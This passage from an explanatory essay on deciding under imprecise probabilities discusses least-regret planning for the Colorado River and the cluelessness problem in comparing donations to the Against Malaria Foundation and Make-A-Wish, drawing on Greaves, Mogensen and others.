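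This assumes the warning comes in time. If it comes too late in half of the bad cases, the expected cost is 40 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 1,000) = £153 million, and the taller wall is slightly better. Late warnings are a real possibility. In follow-on work to the Colorado study, Bloom simulated a planner who starts in 2012 with a probability of 0.25 that the river's supply will decline severely. The supply does decline severely in the simulation, but by 2040 the planner is sure only that it is declining, not yet that the decline is severe.

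The Colorado study is more encouraging. The states and the Bureau of Reclamation have gone ahead with developing the measures that carried the least regret, so the analysis supported a real plan without an agreed forecast. The analysis didn't produce a single best policy, which fits Seamus Bradley's view in one respect. Bloom found that the choice between early and late triggers depended on how planners weighed the cost of new measures against the risk of a shortage.

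Besides ruling out bad options, the analysis showed which disagreements about probability mattered. Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline is about 30 per cent, the measures in the study will probably be insufficient, and the region will need larger changes such as new water markets or pricing. Planners whose estimates of that chance range from 35 to 70 per cent can therefore agree on what to do. If their estimates range from 10 to 60 per cent, they know they need to investigate that probability further. Seamus Bradley similarly argues that in areas exposed to storms, a lower limit on the risk may be enough to show that stricter building codes are worthwhile. His pessimism about local forecasts seems right, but he seems too pessimistic about what people can decide without them.

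We can't tell from this whether the river is better managed as a result, since nobody knows what the states would have built after a conventional analysis.

### When every long-run effect counts

The river study covered a limited list of effects over about 50 years. Some philosophers and charity donors want to count every effect of an action, including effects on people living thousands of years from now. Their credal sets may then be so wide that, for almost any action, they can't tell whether it does more good than harm.

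Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes two versions of this problem. In simple cluelessness, you have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, so it seems fair to let them cancel out. Helping someone across a road, for example, may slightly change which people meet and which children are born, with enormous effects over the centuries. In complex cluelessness, you have reasons on both sides and can't weigh them against each other. Giving out bed nets against malaria saves lives, for example, but it may also change the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

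In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen applies maximality, which rules out an option only if another has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. He compares donating to the Against Malaria Foundation with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Suppose the malaria donation does 100 units more good in the near term, but the difference in long-run effects could be anything from −5,000 to 5,000. The overall difference ranges from −4,900 to 5,100, so maximality permits either donation. If the near-term advantage were ten times larger, the range would be −4,000 to 6,000, and maximality would still permit either.

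Researchers studying unawareness have recently added that people can't even list the relevant outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of essays that our picture of the far future is too coarse to tell us whether an action improves it overall. If he is right, more research on the probabilities of the listed outcomes would not be enough, because much of the uncertainty is about outcomes that aren't on the list.

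One reply is to use a precise probability anyway. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, whose advice on climate policy is to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". This always gives an answer, but here it may depend on a guess. You would give to the malaria charity if your best estimate of the long-run difference were −99, but not if it were −101. It is hard to believe that anyone has evidence precise enough to distinguish those two estimates.

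You could also exclude distributions that you find far-fetched, which might narrow the set enough to rank the donations. The confidence approach gives a principled way to do this when the stakes are low. But it requires a wider set when the stakes are high, and effects on all future people are about the highest stakes there could be, so it would make the donations harder to rank.

Another option is to leave out the effects you are clueless about and choose on the rest, which favours the malaria charity by 100. David Thorstad and Mogensen defended a version of this in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), arguing that simple rules which ignore long-run effects can be reasonable for ordinary decisions. This matches what most donors and governments already do, but it is hard to explain why someone who cares equally about everyone may ignore what could be the largest effects of their choice.

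You can instead accept that neither donation is better overall. You can still act, because maximality permits both, and you may choose on other grounds, such as a duty to people who are suffering now. But you can no longer tell someone who prefers the Make-A-Wish Foundation that they are doing less good.
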